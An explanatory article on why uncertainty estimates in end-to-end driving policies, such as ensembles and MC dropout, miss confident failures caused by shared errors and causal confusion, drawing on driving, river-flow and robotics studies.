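# Confident failures of end-to-end driving policies that uncertainty estimates miss

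## How a driving policy estimates its own uncertainty and calls for a human

An end-to-end driving policy is a model trained as a whole to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Because these policies make mistakes, researchers have proposed that a policy also estimate how uncertain each output is, and that the car alert a human or slow down when the estimate is high. This safeguard depends on the estimate rising when the policy is wrong, but in some failures it stays low.

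In a simple example from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and some of them stopped the car and did not restart it. They call this the inertia problem. In the recorded driving, a car that is standing still is nearly always still a moment later, because it is waiting at a light or in traffic. The policy learns to associate low speed with no throttle, and the association persists after the light has changed. Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as an inertia problem when the car stood still for at least eight seconds before the episode timed out. These failures became more common as they added training data.

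Later models had the same problem. *TransFuser* (2022), a policy that combines cameras with LiDAR (laser range sensing), needed a hand-written rule that makes the car creep forward after it has been still for 55 seconds. In one model, the rule raised the average share of the route completed from 78% to 92%.

Suppose that the car carries five copies of such a policy, all trained on the same recordings, and compares their outputs as a check. If every copy has learned the same association, all five will output zero throttle while the car stands still on a clear road, and the comparison will not reveal the error. This agreement is hypothetical. Neither study measured it, and two of Codevilla and colleagues' copies differed noticeably in how readily they stopped.

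### What the policy takes in, puts out and learns from

In older self-driving systems, engineers built separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a system end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to outputs for the final driving action or plan. The inputs may include camera images, LiDAR, radar, the car's own speed, maps and route commands. The output may be steering and throttle, or a trajectory, which is a series of future positions that a simple controller follows. A modern end-to-end policy may still contain parts for detecting objects or mapping the road, as long as developers also optimise those parts for the plan.

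Most of these policies learn by imitation. In imitation learning, and specifically in its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record an expert driver and train the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. The expert can be a person or, as in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, a program with access to the exact state of the simulator. Each training example $i$ consists of the sensor data $o_i$, a navigation command $c_i$ (such as "turn left at the next junction") and the expert's action $a_i$. Training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the total mismatch:

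$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\ell$ measures how far its action is from the expert's. The formula has no term for the reason behind the expert's action. A policy that matches the action using the wrong cue scores as well as one using the right cue, as long as the two cues occur together in the recordings.

On the road, the car also meets situations that differ from the recordings, which is called distribution shift. The shift can come from outside, as when a policy trained in sunshine meets snow, or from the policy itself. A small steering error moves the car slightly off the expert's line, to a view that the expert rarely or never recorded, and the next error is likely to be larger. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or crashes.

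In open-loop testing, researchers feed the policy a recorded drive and compare its planned trajectory with the one the human drove. The test is inexpensive and uses real sensor data, but the policy's output never moves the car. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the test therefore cannot show whether the policy recovers from its own drift, and that it penalises reasonable alternatives, such as merging a little later than the recorded driver did. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it encounters next.

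The restarting problem shows how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. In a recording of a car at a red light, standing still is correct in almost every frame, so a policy that never starts again would look nearly perfect in open loop, but it would never finish the route in closed loop. Likewise, an open-loop test can show whether an uncertainty estimate is high where the plan is poor, but only a closed-loop test shows whether an alarm comes before a crash.

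### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two ways to estimate it

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the situation, and more training data cannot reduce it. For example, a driver approaching a junction cannot know whether the oncoming car will turn. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, give the example of a network that has seen only highways and then receives an image of a dirt track. The network will still output a steering angle, but ideally it would also output high epistemic uncertainty.

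An ordinary network gives one angle and no indication of how much to trust it. MC dropout ("MC" for Monte Carlo, or repeated random sampling) gets an estimate out of a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally disable it after training. MC dropout leaves it on while the car drives:

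1. Take one camera image $x$.
2. Run the network on it $M$ times, with different units switched off each time. This gives $M$ slightly different steering angles, $\hat{y}_1(x), \dots, \hat{y}_M(x)$.
3. Use their mean as the steering command:

$$\bar{y}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat{y}_m(x)$$

4. Use their variance as the uncertainty score:

$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\hat{y}_m(x) - \bar{y}(x)\big)^2$$

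Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes per image on a desktop computer and kept up with their simulator's six frames per second. Their variance also includes a term for noise in the data, but this term is the same for every image, so it doesn't help distinguish risky scenes from safe ones.

In an invented example with $M = 5$, the five angles on a familiar road might be 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1 degrees, with a mean of 2.1 and a variance of 0.04. On the dirt track they might be −6, 9, 1, −2 and 8 degrees, with a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 33.2. The steering command is almost the same in both cases, so only the variance gives a reason to worry about the second.

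A deep ensemble applies the same two formulas to several separate networks. Developers train $M$ networks on the same task and normally the same data, but start each from different random weights and show it the examples in a different order. In the car, every network processes the same image, and the spread of their angles is the uncertainty estimate. Training takes $M$ times as much computation, but the ensemble need not be slow to run. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports 2.5 milliseconds per image for five small steering networks, against 13.6 milliseconds for MC dropout with 32 passes.

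The members can also rate a whole trajectory instead of each producing a steering angle. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020), each member estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given trajectory. High variance across members in the logarithm of that likelihood marks a scene as unfamiliar, and one variant of the policy then asks the expert driver for help.

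Both techniques are based on the idea that training data constrain the networks less in situations with few similar examples, so the networks can differ more there. Disagreement should therefore indicate missing knowledge.

Many current planners already produce a set of candidate trajectories, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes scoring many trajectories and selecting the best as typical practice. The spread of the candidates can serve as the uncertainty estimate. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) starts with a planner that scores 8,192 trajectories. It groups a sample of them into five driving directions and measures how evenly the scores are divided among those directions. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) samples 128 trajectories and uses the variance of their speeds. In driving models built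 on language models, the estimate can come from the probabilities of the output tokens, as in *HiST-VLA* (2026).

These figures are convenient, but they do not distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. Wintel and colleagues note that variance alone cannot separate an unpredictable scene from one the model has not learned. Other planners give no uncertainty figure. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls current end-to-end systems "uncertainty-blind" and proposes a planner that estimates aleatoric uncertainty across a map of the road around the car.

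### From a score to a takeover request

A variance of 33.2 means little until there is a rule for how much is too much. A takeover trigger is such a rule: it alerts the human, or starts a fallback manoeuvre such as braking, when a score crosses a threshold. Grewal and colleagues set theirs as follows:

1. Let the policy drive in normal conditions (in their case, a sunny simulated track) and record the uncertainty score for every frame.
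2. Divide the recording into short windows of equal length and keep the highest score in each window.
3. Fit a probability distribution to these maxima. They use a Gamma distribution, which suits positive quantities with a long upper tail.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, for instance one normal window in a thousand, and set the threshold at the value that the fitted distribution exceeds that often.
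5. During later driving, compute the highest score in each window and raise the alarm if it is above the threshold.

If each window lasts one second, choosing a rate of one in a hundred in step 4 means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, and a rate of one in a thousand means one about every 17 minutes. The procedure needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage because dangerous failures are rare and expensive to collect. But this also means that the threshold only separates usual scores from unusual ones, and only testing can show whether unsafe driving is more likely when scores are unusual.

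Other triggers are simpler. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) combines the spread of candidate trajectories within a frame and the change in the average trajectory from one frame to the next into a single score. It asks for human input the first time that score passes a fixed threshold. Wintel and colleagues set the target speed to zero when the speed variance is too high.

An alarm has to come early enough before a failure to be useful, and the interval between the two is called the lead time. Grewal and colleagues looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure. They cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. At that speed, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

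Two further numbers describe how well a trigger works. Recall is the share of failures that an alarm preceded, and precision is the share of alarms that a failure followed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$TP$ (true positives) counts the failures with a timely alarm, $FN$ (false negatives) the failures without one, and $FP$ (false positives) the alarms with no failure. If a car fails 100 times, and the trigger warns of 80 failures in time but also raises 40 false alarms, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. Grewal and colleagues give recall more weight because a missed failure is worse than an unnecessary warning.

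Low precision is still a serious defect. When Sima and colleagues replaced the plan with a preset safe trajectory whenever uncertainty was high, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7. But the car barely moved, which itself makes collisions less likely, and the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to 8.2.

### Four cases, one of them silent

At any moment the policy's output is either safe or unsafe, and its variance is either below the threshold or above it. That gives four cases:

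| | Variance below the threshold | Variance above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe output** | No alarm, and none needed | False alarm |
| **Unsafe output** | Confident failure: no alarm | Failure with a warning |

A confident failure is an unsafe output for which the policy's own uncertainty estimate stays below the alarm threshold. In the earlier example, the five angles averaged 2.1 degrees. If the road bent and the car needed 12 degrees to stay on it, the variance would still be 0.04, because variance measures how far the outputs lie from their own mean and doesn't depend on the correct angle.

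Wintel and colleagues recorded a case of this kind in simulation. Their planner changed lanes during a right turn and collided with the vehicle to its right, and the speed variance did not spike beforehand. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few or too one-sided examples of such situations.

Whether a failure counts as confident depends partly on the threshold. With a lower threshold, some failures that would have come without a warning now come with one, but there are also more false alarms. If the variance during a failure is no higher than in ordinary safe driving, a threshold low enough to catch the failure would also trigger false alarms during much of ordinary driving.

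A policy can end up in this position in at least four ways. One is causal confusion, in which the policy learns to act on a cue that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it, as with low speed in the car that did not restart. A policy can also depend on a shortcut cue, an input that predicts the right answer in the training or test data without the scene understanding the task requires. An attacker can place an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to make a vision model err when a camera sees it. Finally, the members of an ensemble can have a shared error, where all of them are wrong in the same direction. These can overlap. If all five copies in the stationary car have learned to stay put, causal confusion produced the mistake, and comparing the copies does not reveal it because they share the error.

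## Why agreement between models does not reveal an error they share

Comparing models with one another shows only how they differ, so it cannot distinguish five models that all wrongly keep the car stopped from five that are all right. Simple algebra makes this precise and also shows how an ensemble's usefulness depends on how similar its members' errors are.

### What the spread leaves out

Let $y(x)$ be the correct steering angle for camera image $x$, and $\hat{y}_m(x)$ the output of ensemble member $m$. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, a study of river-flow forecasts, split each member's error into two parts:

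$$\hat{y}_m(x) - y(x) = b(x) + \delta_m(x)$$

The first part, $b(x)$, is the shared error. It is the average error that the training procedure produces on this image, taken over all possible random starts. The second part, $\delta_m(x)$, is what member $m$'s own random start and order of examples add, and it averages out to zero over many starts. Averaging the equation over the $M$ members gives the error of the ensemble's mean output:

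$$\bar{y}(x) - y(x) = b(x) + \bar{\delta}(x)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives each member's distance from the mean:

$$\hat{y}_m(x) - \bar{y}(x) = \delta_m(x) - \bar{\delta}(x)$$

The shared error $b(x)$ cancels out of these distances. The variance used as the uncertainty score depends only on the distances, so it is the same whether $b(x)$ is zero or 80 degrees.

Suppose that the road bends and the correct steering angle is 10°, but the five members of an ensemble output 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1° and 2.2°. Their mean is 2.0°, so the ensemble is wrong by 8°. Their spread (standard deviation) is only 0.14°, less than a fiftieth of the error. If the road were nearly straight and the correct angle were 2°, the same five outputs would all be within 0.2° of correct. The spread is the same in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate them.

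The algebra also applies to MC dropout, with the $M$ passes treated as the members. Those passes all come from one set of trained weights, so any error the network has learned is likely to appear in most of them.

### Why more members barely help

The example above is a single scene. Over many scenes, we can treat the members' errors as random quantities with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two members: 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Squaring the mean error produces $M$ squared terms, each worth $\sigma^2$ on average, and $M(M-1)$ cross terms, each worth $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives

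$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{y} - y)^2\big] = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right]$$

The expected squared spread is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\big] = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

provided that the variance formula divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$, the usual correction for small samples. Only the term $(1-\rho)/M$ shrinks as the ensemble grows. The term $\rho$ stays, and it is missing from the spread. With $\sigma = 5°$, the two formulas give these typical (root-mean-square) values:

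| Correlation $\rho$ | Error of the mean, $M = 5$ | Error of the mean, $M = 50$ | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24° | 0.71° | 5.00° |
| 0.5 | 3.87° | 3.57° | 3.54° |
| 0.9 | 4.80° | 4.75° | 1.58° |
| 0.99 | 4.98° | 4.98° | 0.50° |

At a correlation of 0.9, going from five networks to fifty reduces the error by 0.05°, and the spread remains about a third of the error. At a correlation of 0.5, the spread is close to the error, so the correct angle behaves like the output of one more member. Gallant and Wilson define a well-calibrated ensemble this way.

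Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) saw the error level off in this way in particle physics. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, they trained ensembles of up to 128 networks to approximate a computationally demanding calculation of how likely certain particle collisions are. The average relative error first fell with the square root of the ensemble size, as it should for independent errors, then levelled off at about 5 parts in 100,000.

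The bias was larger in deliberately small networks. A single small network overestimated 55.5% of the test points, and so did the average of the whole ensemble. Training for ten times as long had no significant effect on the bias. Larger networks reduced it by up to a factor of 100 for the largest values, so the main cause was that each small network was too simple for the task, which adding more small networks doesn't change.

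### Five sources of uncertainty, of which an ensemble measures one

A shared error counts as epistemic uncertainty, since better data or a better model would remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that the common estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. Their starting point is a standard result in statistics. For squared error, the expected error of a prediction splits into three terms:

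$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Noise is the aleatoric part. Bias and variance are both epistemic, but the estimates in common use report only variance. To show what is missing, Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best model that the chosen architecture can represent.
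- Estimation bias is the systematic gap between that best model and the average model that training actually produces. It comes from limited data and from regularisation, which means any device that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large weights.
- Data uncertainty is how much the result would change with a different training set of the same size from the same source.
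- Procedural uncertainty is how much it would change with a different random start or order of examples.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from distribution shift.

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples, so the spread of their predictions measures procedural uncertainty. A mistake that comes from the particular recordings the developers happened to collect is part of $b(x)$, because every member trained on those recordings.

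Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a task with one input and a known answer. The target is $\sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$ plus noise with variance $x^4$. For $x$ below 0.4, the curve oscillates rapidly and has almost no noise, so a good method should give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and noisy, so the uncertainties should be reversed. They trained a deep ensemble whose members each output a prediction and a noise estimate. Below 0.4, regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, and they all missed the curve in the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. The noise estimate was too high.

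A second experiment measured how much of the variance the ensemble captured. The researchers drew 20 new training sets from the same formula and trained ten networks on each. The variation among these 200 networks, which includes both data and procedural uncertainty, exceeded the estimate from an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The other methods they tried also underestimated this variation, including ensembles that train each member on a resampled version of the data.

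These are small problems, although the paper's appendix reports the same pattern on a real dataset. They don't indicate how large the omission is in a driving policy, and developers can't measure it by collecting 20 new datasets from the world's roads. The paper recommends treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. A lower bound is awkward for a takeover trigger because, although a high value is a reason to call the human, a low value doesn't show that it is safe to keep driving.

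### Can a learned noise estimate make up for it?

A reasonable objection is that the shared error still showed up in the synthetic experiment, though misclassified as aleatoric uncertainty. A car that adds its epistemic and aleatoric estimates and hands over control when the total is high would still be warned.

The objection is right about how the learned estimate works. A network that predicts its own noise typically outputs both an angle $\hat{y}(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ (which here depends on the image, unlike the fixed $\sigma$ above), and training minimises the average over examples of

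$$\frac{\big(y_i - \hat{y}(x_i)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x_i)} + \log \sigma(x_i)$$

The first term is large where the network misses by much more than $\sigma$. The second penalizes the network for outputting a large $\sigma$ everywhere. For a group of similar images, the best value of $\sigma^2$ is the average squared miss, or residual, on those images. The formula does not distinguish misses due to noise from those due to bias. Bahl and colleagues derive that the learned variance converges to the sum of the squared bias, the noise in the data and the scatter from imperfect training. If a policy is always 8° off on a certain kind of bend in the training recordings, it should learn a $\sigma$ of about 8° for such bends.

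Training teaches the policy to predict a large $\sigma$ only for scenes where it makes errors during training, and a policy that relies on a shortcut cue does not make them. Suppose that in every recorded bend there was a car ahead taking the same bend, and the policy has learned to copy that car's direction. Its steering closely matches the expert's in all these recordings, so it learns a small $\sigma$ for scenes with a car ahead. Then, on a new road, the car ahead goes straight on into a side street while the main road bends. The policy steers straight, and nothing in its training has linked this kind of scene with a large error. $\sigma$ may still happen to be large, because a network's output in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict, but the training procedure gives no reason to expect it.

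Agreement between models also does not reveal errors in the recordings. If a faulty sensor had logged every steering angle 2° too low, all the models would reproduce the offset, and it would not appear in the residuals. Bahl and colleagues note that a constant shift in all the training data cannot be detected without outside information.

Policies with a constant noise term, like the one Michelmore and colleagues used, lack even this partial protection, because the term cannot increase on images where the policy is biased.

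### Why separately trained networks make the same mistakes

Networks with different random starts can err in the same direction, even though millions of their weights differ, because almost everything else about them is the same.

They learn from the same recordings. If two cues always occur together there, no member gets any evidence about which one matters.

Ensemble members also minimise the same loss, which can itself cause a shared error. If half the recorded drivers passed a van parked in the road on the left, steering −10°, and half passed it on the right, steering +10°, the single angle that minimises the squared error is the average, 0°. Well-trained members will therefore agree closely and all steer towards the van.

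Architecture and regularisation matter too. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, worked out a simple case with images of handwritten digits. (Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not.) The pixels in the corners of these images are black in every training example, so their value is always zero:

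1. In a network whose first layer gives each pixel its own weights, the weights on a corner pixel are always multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the training loss.
2. Standard training includes a penalty on large weights. Nothing counteracts it here, and it drives these weights towards zero.
3. The same happens in every member of a deep ensemble, whatever its random start.
4. If something appears in the corner at test time, all members ignore it, and it causes no disagreement.

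Izmailov and colleagues count this as an advantage because the new content in their tests was noise. But the same mechanism would make all members ignore new content that matters, such as a pedestrian in a part of the image that had been empty in every recording. This example is hypothetical, and the mechanism takes a different form in convolutional networks, which are common in vision systems and reuse the same weights across the whole image. Still, the mechanism shows how training can remove the differences that an ensemble relies on. Without the penalty, the corner weights would have kept their random starting values, and the members would have reacted differently to the new content.

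A fourth cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones. Once a simple feature fits the data, little error remains to drive the learning of other features. Starting from different random weights doesn't change which feature is simplest. In the example of the car that would not restart, the policy receives the car's speed directly as a single number, whereas it has to find the colour of a traffic light in a small patch of pixels somewhere in the image. Every copy may well come to rely on the speed.

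Even a more thorough method may not preserve the useful differences. A Bayesian neural network averages over all possible settings of the weights, counting a setting more heavily the better it fits the data and the more plausible it was beforehand. Researchers often describe MC dropout and deep ensembles as approximations to this average that need much less computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used a very computationally intensive sampling method to approximate the average much more closely. The resulting networks beat even large deep ensembles in many tests, but they were less robust to distribution shift than ordinary networks. On heavily pixelated photographs, one such Bayesian average classified 44% correctly, against 69% for a single ordinary network, although the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points better on clean photographs.

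Izmailov and colleagues traced this to the same unconstrained weights. A Bayesian average leaves them random, so when the corner pixels are no longer black, these weights multiply the new values and disturb the prediction. The sampled networks differ in ways that the data never tested, which is nearly the opposite of sharing an error, and even harmless noise can disrupt their predictions. In a car, this would probably cause worse steering and many false alarms.

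Network size may also matter. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Fellaji and Pennerath that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks can collapse as the networks grow. One would expect the opposite, since a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. This may or may not also happen in large driving models.

### Measurements on rivers and a walking robot

Two studies outside driving show how far the spread can fall short of the error in practice. Gallant and Wilson trained ten networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada from temperature, precipitation and terrain features. The networks had the same architecture and training data, from 1980 to 2005, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of training examples. For 2013 to 2022, the researchers divided the typical error size by the spread, with a correction that gives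 a well-calibrated ensemble a ratio of 1.

The ratio was about 2 over most of the range of flows. It rose to 5.8 for the highest tenth of flows, and to 17.9 on the 603 occasions when a river exceeded its highest flow from the training years. By the formulas above, with ten members, a ratio of 2.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 between the members' measured errors, and a ratio of 17.9 to a correlation above 0.99.

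Not all of this comes from the networks. Gallant and Wilson compared all ten forecasts with the same gauge reading, so any gauge error counts as an error shared by all ten, and gauges are less accurate in floods. Sorting days by actual flow also selects the days that the networks underestimated. When they sorted by predicted flow instead, the ratio for the top tenth was 4.3. They argue that typical gauge errors of 10% to 20% at high flows are too small to explain the rapid growth.

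The second study uses a model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot, so that a control policy can train inside the model instead of on the robot. The method penalises the policy for going where the members of an ensemble disagree. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the model and also tested an ensemble of five networks trained separately from different random starts. After 100 prediction steps, or two seconds, the average error was 5.2 times the average spread, compared with 0.8 times for a calibrated ensemble. Only 15% of the errors lay within one standard deviation, when 68% should have. These figures come from four test trajectories.

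Shared error explains only part of this overconfidence. At every step, Singh's test fed all five members their average prediction, as the method under study does, so the error could build up over time but the members' differences could not. When each member continued from its own predictions instead, 60% of the errors lay within one standard deviation. The first step is a cleaner test because nothing has accumulated yet, and the squared error at that step was 2.6 times what the spread implied.

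Ensembles whose members share most of their weights did worse. In the robot model's original design, five small output networks take their input from one common network, so each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh trained such ensembles on the same data, and their average error after 100 steps was 10.5 times the spread between members. The design would be attractive in a car because it saves a lot of computation.

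The robot model also learned a variance for each prediction, but this failed because the loss in the code is smallest when the variance is zero, however noisy the data are. In the released version of the model, the learned standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step.

In both studies, though, the spread ranked predictions well by reliability. On the released robot model, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90 over the first 100 steps. On the rivers, discarding the 10% of cases with the largest spread reduced the typical error of the rest to 29% of its original value. A perfect ordering would have reduced it to 14%, and a random one would have left it unchanged. Much of this reduction occurred because large flows have large errors. Discarding the cases with the highest predicted flow instead reduced the typical error to 35%.

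For a takeover trigger, the ranking of the spreads matters more than their size. If the spread were always a fifth of the error, developers could divide the threshold by five. But changing the threshold cannot correct for a scene in which $b(x)$ is large while the members' individual errors stay within their usual range. A few such scenes would hardly affect a rank correlation over a whole test set. The river data also suggest some caution, because the ranking was weaker among the highest tenth of flows, where it was most needed. Discarding the 10% of these cases with the largest spreads reduced the typical error only to 61%, whereas a perfect ordering would have reduced it to 21%.

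### When the members do disagree

Members of an ensemble do not always share their errors. Training data can often be fit in several ways, so one network may rely on the right cue and another on an accidental one. Random initialization can determine which cue a network learns. Researchers call this underspecification. Such networks perform equally well on any test that resembles the training data, but their predictions diverge when the cues no longer occur together. The ensemble's spread then rises, and a trigger based on it can respond. The two CARLA policies that differed in how readily they stopped may be an example.

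An experiment by Izmailov and colleagues produced what look like both outcomes. They altered the training images of handwritten digits so that a set of ten pixels gave away the correct digit, and then tested the networks on images without this cue. They compared single networks with ensembles of ten, for two architectures:

| | Single network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 88.70% correct | 88.73% correct |
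| Convolutional network | 48.63% correct | 72.99% correct |

Averaging can correct a mistake only where the members' outputs differ. It barely helped the fully connected networks, which suggests that they made nearly all the same mistakes. The convolutional networks relied on the cue much more heavily, but averaging raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points, which means that they made different mistakes and their disagreement could have served as a warning. Izmailov and colleagues did not report disagreement, so this is an inference from the accuracy figures.

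The cue and the training images were the same in both cases, and only the architecture differed. Developers probably could not have predicted from performance on the training data which kind of network would share its errors. Unless they deliberately train the members to differ, they need test scenes in which the cue does not indicate the correct action. They can then measure the policy's error directly on those scenes.

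## Causal confusion in policies that imitate drivers

Suppose two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of an expert driver. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both match the expert closely in training, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in nearly every recorded frame in which the expert is braking, so network A learns to brake when the light is on. But when network A is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it fails to brake when a pedestrian steps into the road.

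This thought experiment comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The policy treats an effect of braking as the cause, and its training error does not reveal the mistake.

### Why more information can make driving worse

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the example, one arrow runs from the pedestrian to the expert's braking and another from the braking to the light, but none runs from the light back to the braking. The light still predicts whether the expert will brake in the next frame, because braking lasts many frames. If the light is on, the expert was braking a moment ago, and the pedestrian is probably still in the road.

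In the notation of de Haan and colleagues, $X^t$ is everything the policy observes at time $t$, and $A^t$ is the expert's action. Some components of $X^t$, such as the pedestrian, cause $A^t$, while others, such as the light, are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence every component of $X^t$, so a nuisance variable can be correlated with $A^t$ without causing it. When the policy drives, its own actions replace the expert's in $Z^t$. The pedestrian is still a reason to brake, but the light now shows only what the policy did a moment earlier.

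Someone could separate the two cues by switching the light on and off by hand and watching whether the expert's braking changed, but ordinary recordings contain no such experiment.

Adding the dashboard image can therefore improve the fit to the data while making the driving worse. A network can ignore an extra input, so adding one does not raise the lowest training error it could reach and often lowers it. The dashboard light is also an easier cue than a pedestrian, who may be small or half hidden. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because the expert drove in those too.

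De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the policy's input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the other, they replaced the number with random noise or left the symbol off the screen. Both conditions used the same network architecture and demonstrations.

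All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out expert data. The policies that didn't see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the extra symbol was better at predicting the expert's held-out actions but worse at playing the game.

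De Haan and colleagues planted the cue in these tasks. For driving, they cite results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, from policies trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's own past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. However, it covered 46% less distance and needed 2.3 times as many interventions. It also had 1.9 times as many collisions, though these counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues read this as strong evidence of causal confusion, but the comparison does not show which part of the history made the policy drive worse.

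### Repeating the last action

Giving a policy several past camera frames lets it estimate how fast the car ahead is moving, which a single frame does not show, but successive frames also reveal what the policy's own car has just done. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe how this can lead a policy to repeat its previous action. In their example, an expert waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green, so the recorded actions are a long run of braking followed by a long run of throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the recording at every step except the switch from brake to throttle, but when it controls the car, it keeps braking and never drives off.

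Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its inputs. Both conditions usually hold in driving.

Their experiments used six simulated robots, not cars. The policies received the robot's joint positions in the last two frames, but not its velocities. To detect copying, the researchers trained a separate small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies its own past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. This was true on all six tasks, with a prediction error about 3 times lower than for the expert on one robot and 38 times lower on another. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when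 it should have bent. Some instances of another robot never started to move.

Policies with two frames still did better than policies with one on five of the six tasks, because a single frame leaves out so much information. So removing the past frames is not an obvious solution, even when the policy misuses them.

### Staying stopped

In the inertia problem, the cue is the car's own speed. Codevilla and colleagues gave their policies the speed as an input because a policy that doesn't know it cannot tell whether to accelerate or brake. Their recordings have ten frames per second, so an expert who waits at a red light for 30 seconds produces 300 frames with zero speed and zero throttle. When the light turns green, the expert may press the throttle for two frames before the car starts to move. A policy that always outputs zero throttle at zero speed is right in 300 of these 302 frames, or 99.3%.

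More recordings of the same kind do not change this proportion. Codevilla and colleagues argue that performance can even get worse, because common behaviour such as waiting accumulates faster than the variety of situations does. When they trained policies on 100 hours of driving instead of 10, the share of episodes that timed out in an unfamiliar town without traffic rose from 4% to 42% in unfamiliar weather, but fell from 12.7% to 7.7% in familiar weather. These figures include any episodes in which the car was moving but did not reach its goal in time.

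The difference may come from how the policy recognises traffic lights. A green light looks different in rain at sunset, but zero speed is the same number in any weather, so a policy that cannot recognise the light has little except its speed to rely on. The red-light figures fit this explanation. The extra data reduced the share of red lights that the policy ran from 47% to 27% in familiar conditions, but raised it from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather, where it also increased timeouts.

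### What this would do to an ensemble's variance

The argument that causal confusion produces confident failures has four steps:

1. The cue predicts almost every training label.
2. Networks with different random starts all learn to use it.
3. When the cue and the correct action come apart, all the members output the same wrong action.
4. The variance stays below the threshold, and no alarm sounds.

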